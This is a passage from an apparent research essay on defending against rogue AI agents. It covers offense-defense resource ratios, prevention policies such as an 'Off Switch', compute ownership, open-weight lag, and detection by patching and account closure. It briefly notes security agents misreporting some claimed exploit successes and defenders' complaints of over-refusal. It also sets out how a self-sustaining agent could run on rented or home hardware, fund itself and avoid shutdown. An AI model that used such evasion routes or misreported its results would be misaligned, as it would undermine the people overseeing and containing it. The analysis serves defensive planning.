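Recklessness can come from an AI's owner rather than the AI itself. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that developers learn to build AGI that follows orders, and that many people then get one. Vicious owners can order theirs to attack first while better people are still hoping for peace. Each rogue agent is then perfectly aligned with its owner, so progress in alignment would not stop it.

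### The price of defence

Barak uses r for the resources needed to offset one unit of attack, and he complained that some critics seemed to treat it as infinite. One of them answered that a finite r can still be too high. Two hundred years ago, stopping an asteroid heading for Earth would have taken finite resources, but nobody had them or could have assembled them in time.

Defenders may be able to meet Barak's condition, D > rA, for one dangerous technology. With several, the attackers can wait to see which defence is weakest and put everything into that one, while the defenders have to prepare for them all. If work on one defence contributes nothing to the others, the total needed is

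D > A × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

where D and A are the two sides' resources, as before, and each r is the price of defence against one technology.

Suppose attackers have 1 unit of resources and defenders have 99, all of it available for defence. There are five dangerous technologies, and offsetting one unit of attack takes 5, 8, 15, 30 and 50 units respectively. The defenders could easily counter any one of them, since the hardest takes about half of their resources. But countering all five takes 108 units, so the defenders must leave something exposed, and the attackers need only find it. In this example, defenders with 99% of the world's resources lose even though no single technology gives the attackers an overwhelming advantage.

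The sum overstates the resources needed when defences overlap. Better disease monitoring helps against many pathogens, and a computer used for one defence today may be available for another tomorrow. If the defenders could instantly move all their resources to wherever the attack came, they would need only 50 units, the amount required by the most demanding defence. How much they need therefore depends largely on how much warning they get and how quickly they can move resources. They can easily switch compute between tasks, but not vaccine factories or filtered buildings.

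Nobody knows in advance how large an advantage defenders will need against a new technology, which gives the critics another argument. Suppose each new technology has a 5% chance of favouring attackers so much that even a 99 to 1 advantage would not be enough. That may seem an acceptable risk for one technology, but after ten, if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one favours attackers that much is about 40%. The critic who used the asteroid example thought this put the burden of proof on the optimists, who must expect every dangerous technology to be manageable and every defence to be ready on time. The figure would be lower if the risks were correlated, for instance because a very good defending AI was good at countering every kind of attack. It is also only the chance that a winning attack exists, and an attacker would still have to find it, want to use it and get it to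 work.

Engineered disease is the critics' main example. In the discussion of Barak's essay, one critic proposed mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. He guessed that 50 experts with ample money and about ten years could make them, and that even 5,000 experts might not keep deaths below 30% of humanity. Antibiotics could protect some people but would not save most of the world's large plants, on which the food supply depends. If he is right, r is well over 100 for this one technology. Another participant thought mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and that people would eventually counter them. Barak, who said he is not a biologist, was not sure that a lack of intelligence was what limited either side.

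They also disagreed about how quickly destruction becomes harder. Barak expected that killing 99% of people would take at least ten times as much effort as killing 90%. His critic guessed that it would take only about twice as much, and added that an attacker need not kill everyone to win. An AI with 0.1% of the world's resources that destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's would own about two-thirds of what was left, and the contest for influence would start again from there. This makes Barak's comparison to North Korea less reassuring, because North Korea has never had a way to destroy most of what everyone else has.

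The same critic agreed with part of Barak's conclusion. He thought that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than they are, and that defence would probably not be at a great disadvantage once technology reached its limits. But the defences might require extreme sacrifices. To be safe from engineered disease, everyone might have to live inside the equivalent of a maximum-security biological laboratory or give up having a biological body at all, which would be a victory only in a narrow sense. He also thought that American intelligence agencies could perhaps stop a mirror-bacteria project quite easily if they tried, which would take far fewer resources than fighting the disease.

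Digital attacks may be much less favourable to the attacker. Once a defender has fixed a flaw in a program, it can copy the fix to a billion computers for almost nothing, whereas making vaccines requires building factories. The difficulty is getting everyone to install the fix. *Hardening against AI takeover* surveys what society would have to protect, including food, water, nuclear power stations, weapons and self-driving cars, and doubts that anyone could secure all of it. Disconnecting a system from the internet does not fully protect it either. The Stuxnet worm, which people wrote without any help from a superintelligence, reached computers that had been disconnected.

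The finite-ratio argument therefore leads to different conclusions about different harms from rogue agents on widely held hardware. Defenders can probably keep fraud and extortion within bounds, because these crimes do limited damage and defenders can recover when an attack succeeds. But their plans cannot allow for even one successful attack with a disease that kills a third of humanity.

### Why some want prevention first

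If defence might fail and failure would be irreversible, it makes sense to stop the attack before it begins. Seth Herd reached this conclusion in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, writing that probably only non-proliferation or a benevolent takeover can work in the long term. Non-proliferation here means keeping the most capable systems in very few hands.

Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that a single explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings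 would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not work, because traffic can travel through more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. Vermeer thought specialised AI tools were more promising, though still speculative. He also concluded that if no effective response exists, people must prevent any situation that would require one.

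That conclusion is persuasive for the extreme case he studied, but it is of little help in judging smaller ones. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating a network, which may be enough to stop an agent on a few hundred machines. He also thought that countries that had planned together could respond quickly at local and regional levels, so his paper supports preparation as much as prevention.

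In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, go further. They favour an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere. They expect the world to need it eventually for a "Halt", a moratorium on the most advanced AI that could last decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to continue.

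A Halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control and is trying to gain power. Governments would first have to limit the immediate harm. They would then impose a pause of months or years, probably by controlling the large collections of chips that such AI depends on, and use that time to negotiate a more durable arrangement. Barnett and Scher think the United States might be able to pause alone at first if it had a large enough lead, but that otherwise a pause would have to include China from the start.

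Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about the alternative of investing heavily in defensive technology while AI spreads. Like Barak's critics, they argue that some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under an Off Switch and Halt, and the first two as high if governments continue to regulate lightly. These ratings are their own judgements and depend on the Off Switch working. They concede that it would be difficult to build, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

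Other advocates of non-proliferation borrow from the control of nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments already restrict plutonium and the ingredients of nerve gas, and these advocates want them to track high-end AI chips too and stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors. Governments could monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips that report their location. Developers would guard their model weights as closely as other dangerous secrets, and screen requests for malicious uses much as companies that make DNA to order check for known pathogens. The comparison suits chips better than weights because, unlike plutonium, weights can be stolen without anything going missing, and the thief can then quickly make many more copies.

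Byrnes's remedies are more drastic. According to the abstract, the only feasible ones may be to forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, to rely on friendly AGIs that people could not correct or switch off, or to build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He thinks none of them is likely, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively, and a small mistake in carrying out the plan could be disastrous. Relying on friendly AGIs that nobody can correct would also mean giving up the human control that Christiano and Barak both want to preserve.

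Supporters of prevention sometimes overlook that a moratorium on advanced AI would also apply to the defenders, who would have to face existing rogue agents with the models they already had. That might be worthwhile if the moratorium kept far more dangerous agents from appearing, but not if only careful developers obeyed it.

### Prevention after chips and weights have spread

A prevention policy cannot recall a published model, but developers and governments can still decide whether to publish the weights of each new generation. Agents ten years from now will be much less dangerous if they have to run on today's models. Barnett and Scher suggest asking, before a developer releases a model, whether the world could still operate an Off Switch once everybody had a copy. They leave open how to measure this, and they do not claim to know what level of proliferation would make an Off Switch impossible.

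Unpublished weights also need better protection. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that AI projects fell far short of the security needed to keep out the most capable governments. A stolen model would do the same harm as a published one, and defenders might not learn of the theft until they encountered the rogue agent.

Controls on chips weaken more gradually, as software improves. Old chips fail, and governments can keep count of new ones because only a few companies can make them. Barnett and Scher list as an open question what an Off Switch would look like if people could do dangerous things with consumer hardware. That question is already urgent for modest agents, but it may not become urgent for the most capable models for some years, and the delay is valuable if defenders use the time.

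Governments can also control access to the other things an agent needs. To rent a server or order DNA, an agent has to deal with a business, which can ask who the customer is. Barnett and Scher mention identity checks, proof that a customer is human, pathogen screening and a shared norm against cooperating with misaligned AI. These measures work regardless of which model an agent uses or where its chips are. A criminal can get around many of them by lending the agent his name and bank account, so they should be more effective against a self-sustaining agent than against one with a human sponsor.

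*Hardening against AI takeover* finds the same merit in protecting likely targets, which is one of the few measures that would still help after everyone had the weights. The locks on a water company's control room would stay in place even if a careless or malicious person stripped the safety training from a downloaded model. However, the work would be slow, and the paper expresses doubt that governments will pay for it while many officials remain unconvinced of the danger.

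Prevention and superior resources can also support each other. In the example with five technologies, the defenders needed 108 units against attackers with 1 unit, but had only 99. They could find another 9 units or keep a tenth of the chips out of the attackers' hands. The attackers would then have 0.9 units, and the five defences together would require 97.2 units, slightly less than the defenders have.

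## How much computing power each side could bring to the contest

Christiano's 99 to 1 ratio is a round number that doesn't come from counting chips. Lawful owners do hold most of the world's compute by actual count, but they have already committed most of it to other work. A unit of compute is also more useful to the side with the better model, so the size of the defenders' advantage depends partly on how long they can keep a better model than the ones anyone can download.

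### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

AI models of any given quality get cheaper to train every year, which helps both sides. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled who gains from this. A developer invests i dollars in training. The price performance of hardware, f_h, converts the money into a number of operations, b. The efficiency of algorithms, f_a, converts those operations into performance, p. Putting the two steps together gives

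p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something engineers can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

AI chips and algorithms both improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, halved every nine months because of better algorithms. Training a model to that accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

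Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also get better performance.

A toy model shows how efficiency gains can spread a dangerous capability while leaving the largest developers ahead. Suppose performance equals the number of zeros in a developer's budget, so a company with $1 billion scores 9 and a criminal group with $1 million scores 6. Each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 1 to both scores. If a dangerous capability requires a score of 10, the company reaches it after one such gain and the criminals reach it after four. By then the company scores 13 and is still 3 points ahead.

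The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. If scores above 11 bring no further benefit, the company reaches the ceiling after two gains and loses its lead once the criminals reach it after five. Computers reached such a ceiling in recognising handwritten digits, which they have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Diminishing returns can have much the same effect.

Some of a rogue agent's tasks may, like reading digits, have a performance ceiling that an adequate model can reach. If a server has an old, well-known flaw, an adequate model can break into it as reliably as an excellent one, so the defender gains nothing from having the better model. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders near a ceiling would still have more inference compute, so they could run more copies of their model, or faster ones. The quantity of chips therefore matters most on tasks where the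 leaders' models are no longer better.

In other contests, a slight lead matters a lot. A share-trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take nearly all the profit, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating wherever one side can gain only by beating the other. Searching for an unknown software flaw is partly like this, because whoever finds it first can either repair it or exploit it.

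The model simplifies by assuming that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that everyone can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret, which widens their lead. But a criminal who downloads published weights pays nothing for training and needs only enough chips to run the model. So for rogue agents on widely held hardware, the gap between the two sides depends mainly on how soon somebody publishes a comparable model or lets one be stolen. If all publication stopped, the access effect would still let more and more people train such models themselves, though much later.

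Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers' lead could also narrow if they put safety ahead of new capabilities. And some dangerous capabilities don't need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help somebody design a pathogen.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

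The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This growing share helps the defenders if these companies are among them. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that could perform as many operations per second.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Owners take weeks or months to install new chips, so probably only about 12 to 16 million were running. The 29% of chips sold that are held outside the five largest companies amount to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

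Most of those 6 million belong to organisations with no wish to shelter a rogue agent. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, the largest of which is CoreWeave, as well as projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that want their own machines, scientific laboratories and Chinese companies. The smaller clouds are probably the easiest for an agent to use, because they rent chips to strangers. One participant in an online discussion of rogue agents said they had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check.

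Epoch's count also misses some hardware. Its main figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, and it does not show which country a chip is in, which matters a great deal to a defender who needs permission to inspect it. Epoch's Nvidia figures leave out gaming cards, so the share of consumer hardware is unclear, though it could be substantial. As a guess to show the scale, ten million gaming cards, each with a tenth of the power of an H100, would add 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 6% of the 16 million that may have been running in data centres. A defender would want a proper count of these cards.

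Ownership is a poor guide to how much computing power a defender could use. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 615,000 for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Most of these estimates have wide margins, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five estimates total about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the compute running worldwide at the time if that was 16 million H100-equivalents, and about half if it was 12 million.

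These developers were already using their chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. The big cloud companies rent chips to customers, train their own models and choose the advertisements and posts people see. The 99 units are the combined computing power of everyone except the rogue agents, and nobody is holding them in reserve in case a rogue agent appears. Even Google, the largest single owner, has only about a quarter of the total.

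The frontier developers' share of computing power may grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the growth would probably slow before then, because total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Organising a defence would be easier with two companies than with hundreds, but the world would then depend heavily on those two.

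Assuming that the rogue agents have 1% of the world's compute is generous to them, since that would be 160,000 of 16 million H100-equivalents. Even at the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues paid for an older A100, renting that many chips would cost $1.4 to $2.8 billion a year. The agents would have to steal much of the hardware or earn as much as a large company. In the same online discussion, a participant who thought rogue agents would be very hard to eliminate still expected the world to shut them out of most of the chip supply. Their real share today is surely far below 1%, so the examples below describe a bad future rather than the present.

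### How far open-weight models lag behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which matter more here than general ability.

Four months makes a noticeable but not enormous difference in quality. Epoch AI finds that the best score on an index combining many tests has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly 5 points every four months. If the defenders had OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, the rogue agents would have something like o1, which was released in December 2024 and scores 4.4 points lower.

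An agent that has to fit on home equipment is further behind. According to Epoch AI, a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. These comparisons stop in August 2025, and the gap may have changed since.

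The lag also gives defenders time to repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues regard the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people as critical for preparing. A bank with a good security team can do a lot in four months, but a small hospital that updates its software once a year may still have the flaw when open-weight models catch up.

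Rogue agents are unlikely to close the gap by training a better model themselves. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes projects that train models on computers connected over the internet. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the useful computing speed of a frontier data centre. Such projects have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doubts they can keep growing so fast and doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

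Rogue agents could get quite far with widely held hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. A botnet of the same size might do the same, if the computers' owners didn't notice their machines running at full capacity for three months. The resulting model would be years out of date, and a rogue agent could download a better one for free.

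### What widely held hardware can run

The lag in months is only half the story, since an agent must also have enough memory to hold the model. The calculation is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate, and 4 bits is a common compromise for people with limited hardware. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, needs about 525 GB at 4 bits. A high-end gaming card typically has 24 GB, so the weights alone would fill 22 cards. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, has about 22 billion parameters by Epoch's count and needs about 11 GB, which leaves more than half of one card free.

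The agent needs some of that free space because a model stores intermediate results for all the text it is working on, and an agent in the middle of a long job may be working on a great deal of text. Twenty-two cards would therefore be too few for the larger model in practice.

An agent with money can use data-centre chips instead of gaming cards. Eight chips with 80 GB each have 640 GB of memory, enough for the 525 GB model and some text. At the price Air and colleagues paid for one chip, eight would cost $70,000 to $140,000 a year. A modest fraud would not cover that, but one successful ransom could pay for years of use.

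An agent could not feasibly train the large model on gaming cards spread over 22 different homes without special methods, because the computers have to exchange updates for every parameter. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over such connections would take 5,000 years using the usual procedure.

Inference needs much less communication. Each card can hold a few of the model's layers, do its part of the calculation and pass a short list of numbers to the next card. The cards do this once for every token (a word or piece of a word). If the list is 16 kilobytes, a plausible size for a large model, a home connection can send it in about 2 milliseconds.

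Internet delay is a bigger problem than the amount of data. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel from one home to another, each step takes 32 milliseconds, and a token needs about 0.7 seconds to pass through all 22 homes. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each command would take almost 12 minutes per command. A model that fits on one card could write as many tokens in well under a minute.

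Reading is faster than writing because the cards can pass along many tokens at once, but 100,000 tokens of log files would still put 1.6 GB through every connection and take about three and a half minutes. Larger models lose a smaller share of their capacity to communication, because doubling the width of each layer doubles the data each card has to send but quadruples the calculation. Widening the layers doesn't shorten the delay between homes, and if one owner switches off the computer, the whole chain stops until a replacement has loaded the same layers.

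During the delays, a card that has passed on its numbers for one task can begin another, so a network of this kind might serve many slow agents at a tolerable total speed. These agents could write fraudulent emails or run a slow scam, but they would do badly against a defender who was fixing security holes minute by minute.

Putting all 22 cards in one building removes most of the delay but makes them easier to find. At 350 to 450 watts each, they would draw 8 to 10 kilowatts under full load. Somebody would also have to buy and install them. Gaming cards are readily available, and a self-sustaining agent could pay a person to do it, but police could then question that person.

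So the agents with the shortest lag will mostly run on rented servers, where a provider bills for the machine and may check the customer's identity. Agents on ordinary home equipment will be harder to find, but they will be either 6 to 12 months behind or very slow. Most of what follows assumes that the agents lag by only four months, which makes them somewhat stronger on average than a mixed population would be.

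### What 1% of the defenders' compute is worth

In an illustrative example, the defenders have 99 units of compute and the rogue agents have 1. The rogue agents use all of theirs in the contest. If the defenders assign 1% of theirs to defence, they bring 0.99 units against 1 and lose their advantage.

The last of Christiano's eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that people care about things besides long-run influence, so they use only part of their resources in the contest, while an unaligned AI may use everything. He suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. By that count, defenders who hold 99 units but commit only 1% of them enter the contest with 0.99 against the AI's 1, and the symmetry argument implies that they would get about half of the influence instead of 99%.

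Dai thought Christiano "too glib" in treating this as a one-time loss. He was not convinced it would happen only once, and he thought even a single loss might deprive people of much of the value they could have had from the future.

A company that has assigned too little compute to defending against rogue agents can move chips from other tasks as soon as it sees a reason to, but this would be expensive. Raising the defenders' share of the world's running compute from 1% to 5% would take another 640,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Chips were already scarce in 2026, when rental prices rose by about 30%. The company would lose the revenue from the chips it moved, while everyone else, including its competitors, would share the protection.

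The defenders also have better models, and one way to estimate that advantage is in effective training compute, the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with older algorithms. Epoch finds that the compute in frontier training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. If better algorithms multiply this by another four to six, effective training compute grows by a factor of roughly 15 to 30 each year. Four months is a third of a year, so the lag amounts to the cube root of that growth, a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

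The crudest way to use this factor is to let each of the defenders' units count for 2.5 to 3 of the agents'. The strength of the defence relative to the attack is then

(D × s × q) ÷ A,

where D is the defenders' compute, s is the share they assign to defence, q is the factor for quality and A is the agents' compute. In the example the defenders go from being level to being ahead by between 2.4 and 3.1 to 1. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the growth rate between 15 and 30 times a year.

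| Assumption | Strength of defence for each unit of attack |
|---|---|
| 99 units against 1, 1% assigned, four-month lag | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| No lead in quality | 0.99 |
| Seven-month lag | 4.8 to 7.2 |
| Twelve-month lag | 15 to 30 |
| 0.1% assigned | 0.24 to 0.31 |
| 5% assigned | 12 to 15 |
| Defenders have 40 units instead of 99 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Agents have 0.1 units instead of 1 | 24 to 31 |

The share assigned to defence makes more difference than almost anything else the defenders could change quickly. Going from 1% to 5% helps more than extending the lag from four months to seven, and a developer can't easily extend the lag if a competitor chooses to publish. Assigning only 0.1% would put the defenders behind even with their better models. The 40-unit row roughly represents the five leading developers acting without the cloud companies, other businesses or governments. Those developers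 would be about level with the agents.

The quality factor is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that a model with three times the effective training compute makes each chip three times as useful, which no experiment has shown. The better model may also need more chips to run. If each copy needs twice as many, the factor falls to between 1.2 and 1.6. If new algorithms reach everybody at once, the leaders gain only from their larger training runs. The compute used in those runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, so a four-month lead would be worth a factor of 1.6 to 1.7.

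Ceilings and thresholds could change the answer much more. Where both models can already do the job, as with the old flaw in the server, q is close to 1. Where only the defenders' model can find a flaw, running more copies of the weaker model may never be enough, and q is enormous until the agents' model improves. A single average would hide these differences, because the defenders could be far ahead in finding new flaws but have no lead in writing convincing emails.

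The example also assumes that the agents use all their compute for the contest. A self-sustaining agent could not do this, because it has to earn money for rent, look for new machines and hide. If these tasks take nine-tenths of its compute, only 0.1 units are left for doing harm, and the defenders have the same advantage as in the table's last row. An agent that steals its chips or has a criminal's support needs less compute for these tasks.

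However, each unit of compute used in an attack may take several units to offset. If it takes r units, the defenders need to assign at least r ÷ (99 × q) of their compute. At r = 5 this is about 2%, which would be a large but manageable expense. At r = 50 it is 16 to 20%, more than any one frontier developer used at the end of 2025, and the defenders would have to find that compute before they knew whether an attack was coming.

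The compute needed to fight rogue populations of a more likely size is easy to find. If the agents ran on 1,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI could fight them with about 17,000, which is 1% of what it was using at the end of 2025. It would then have 17 times as much compute as the agents, before counting any advantage in quality. If the agents survived, it would probably be because OpenAI could not find them or had no right to interfere with the machines they ran on.

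## Finding and removing agents on machines the defender does not own

A data centre can run thousands of copies of a defending AI, but none of them can delete a file on a stranger's computer without access to it. The defender has to find the right machine, then get help from its owner or someone the owner has authorised, obtain a legal order, or break in. More chips speed up the search if the defender has data to search, but the most useful records (who rents each server, who pays for it and what it connects to) belong to other companies.

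Suppose a self-sustaining agent runs on 1,000 data-centre chips in 125 rented eight-chip servers. The servers belong to 30 cloud companies in 12 countries. A frontier developer could have many times as much compute as the agent and still be unable to stop a single copy. If all 30 companies knew which servers to switch off, they could shut the agent down in an hour without any AI.

The defender's options range from repairing software, which needs no access to other people's machines, to releasing a program that enters those machines by itself.

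### Repairing software before agents exploit it

An agent that steals compute often needs a software flaw to do it. If a defender finds the flaw first, the software's maintainers can publish a patch for owners to install.

Frontier AI has already made the search for flaws much faster. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used a forthcoming model to examine the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs cloud servers, supercomputers and Android devices. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents picked out the roughly 7% of the code that mattered most for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Other agents then wrote working attacks for the most promising ones. After grouping attacks that relied on the same flaw, OpenAI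 counted 948 distinct flaws that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The AI also wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw.

These flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Repairing them could stop a rogue agent that had broken into one restricted account from taking over the whole computer, but it would not keep the agent out of that account.

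The repairs took longer than the search. When OpenAI's scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the kernel's maintainers had fully patched 61 of the 948 flaws, or about 6%. Another 43 had provisional patches, and developers were publicly discussing 299 more. OpenAI's security researchers review every attack, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers. These checks are warranted, since reviewers found that 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed in an early run had used a different flaw from the one assigned. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a claim that owners have since patched everything. That is hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's coverage. On the day OpenAI announced the model, Help Net Security wrote that OpenAI had so far sent hundreds of reports and was starting with the most serious flaws.

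Even a finished patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* (2026), its programme to help the maintainers of free software, that finding flaws does not by itself protect users and that many maintainers already have more reports than they can sort through. Engineers at its partner, the security firm Trail of Bits, review the findings first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the firm assigned its entire security research organisation and worked across 19 projects.

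A patch can stop several attackers at once. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for breaking into current software, Mozilla patched a flaw in its Firefox browser that GPT-5.5 had helped to find. Five of the six teams that had entered with attacks on Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that they withdrew because of the patch, which would mean that they had all been depending on the same flaw.

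But the supply of flaws does not seem to be running out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained for security work, later found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), said that several generations of frontier models had helped to secure the browser before this one examined it. So a better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders have only their lead of a few months to repair them.

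It is not clear whether repairs are keeping up overall. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November 2026 that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, which quotes him, also cites Google figures showing that monthly reports of flaws had more than doubled since the start of the year. The number of flaws that attackers were exploiting had risen similarly.

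Patches do not hinder an agent that pays for its own server.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Frontier developers can give defenders their best security models before attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, which is meant to help approved defenders confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent, and write and test repairs (OpenAI, *Daybreak*). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the programme's extension to security companies, which build the models into products their customers already use. Those products may be the best way to reach small organisations that have no security researchers.

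Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically to find flaws and to confirm that an attack would work. According to Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires legal declarations about how they will use the models.

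The safeguards make a large difference to how often OpenAI's models carry out requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. In OpenAI's tests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

Some defenders think the restrictions are too tight. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models have refused a large share of many defenders' requests. According to The Vanguard USA, security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safety training removed. OpenAI's figures partly support this complaint, because Blue gave users almost nothing extra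 on these tasks. But the tasks were offensive, and a hospital that wants to check and install patches may not need them. For such defenders, the gap between the two levels is probably much smaller than 2% versus 95%.

The programme has grown as the models have improved. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw into a working attack, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, and it has announced a $1 billion initiative for those who protect essential services such as electricity and water. One of its researchers said the company was devoting "a significant amount" of its most advanced compute to free software at no charge, but gave no figure, so the share could be closer to 0.1% or to 5%.

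Industrial equipment may need this help most. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, tested a frontier model on a mock power plant, giving it very little information. The model distinguished the plant's control equipment from ordinary computers, then found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the devices protecting the grid. A criminal's agent could look for such flaws too, so the value of the early warning depends on how soon power companies can fix them without interrupting the supply.

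All these results come from OpenAI, its partners or its customers, and they measure the discovery of flaws better than the protection of users. The number of machines patched before an attack would be the most useful figure, but it is much harder to measure.

### Closing accounts and stopping payments

If an agent rents its servers, the cloud company can close its account or a bank can stop its payments, so nobody has to break into a computer to take the servers away. Either decision affects only one customer, and a real business cut off by mistake can appeal.

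Frontier AI could help a company connect accounts that seem unrelated. For example, 40 new customers might have different names but write similar support messages, pay from linked accounts and start the same software within minutes of each other. An AI that reads every record may notice this pattern, which a human investigator looking at one customer at a time would probably miss.

Even a very accurate AI can flag mostly innocent customers, because rogue agents are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of which are rogue agents. A quick AI check catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other customers. It will flag 99 agents and about 1,000 innocent customers, so if the company closed every flagged account, about ten of every eleven closures would be mistakes. The company can instead use the defenders' compute to have its best model examine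 the roughly 1,100 flagged accounts in detail, which would take too much compute to do for all million.

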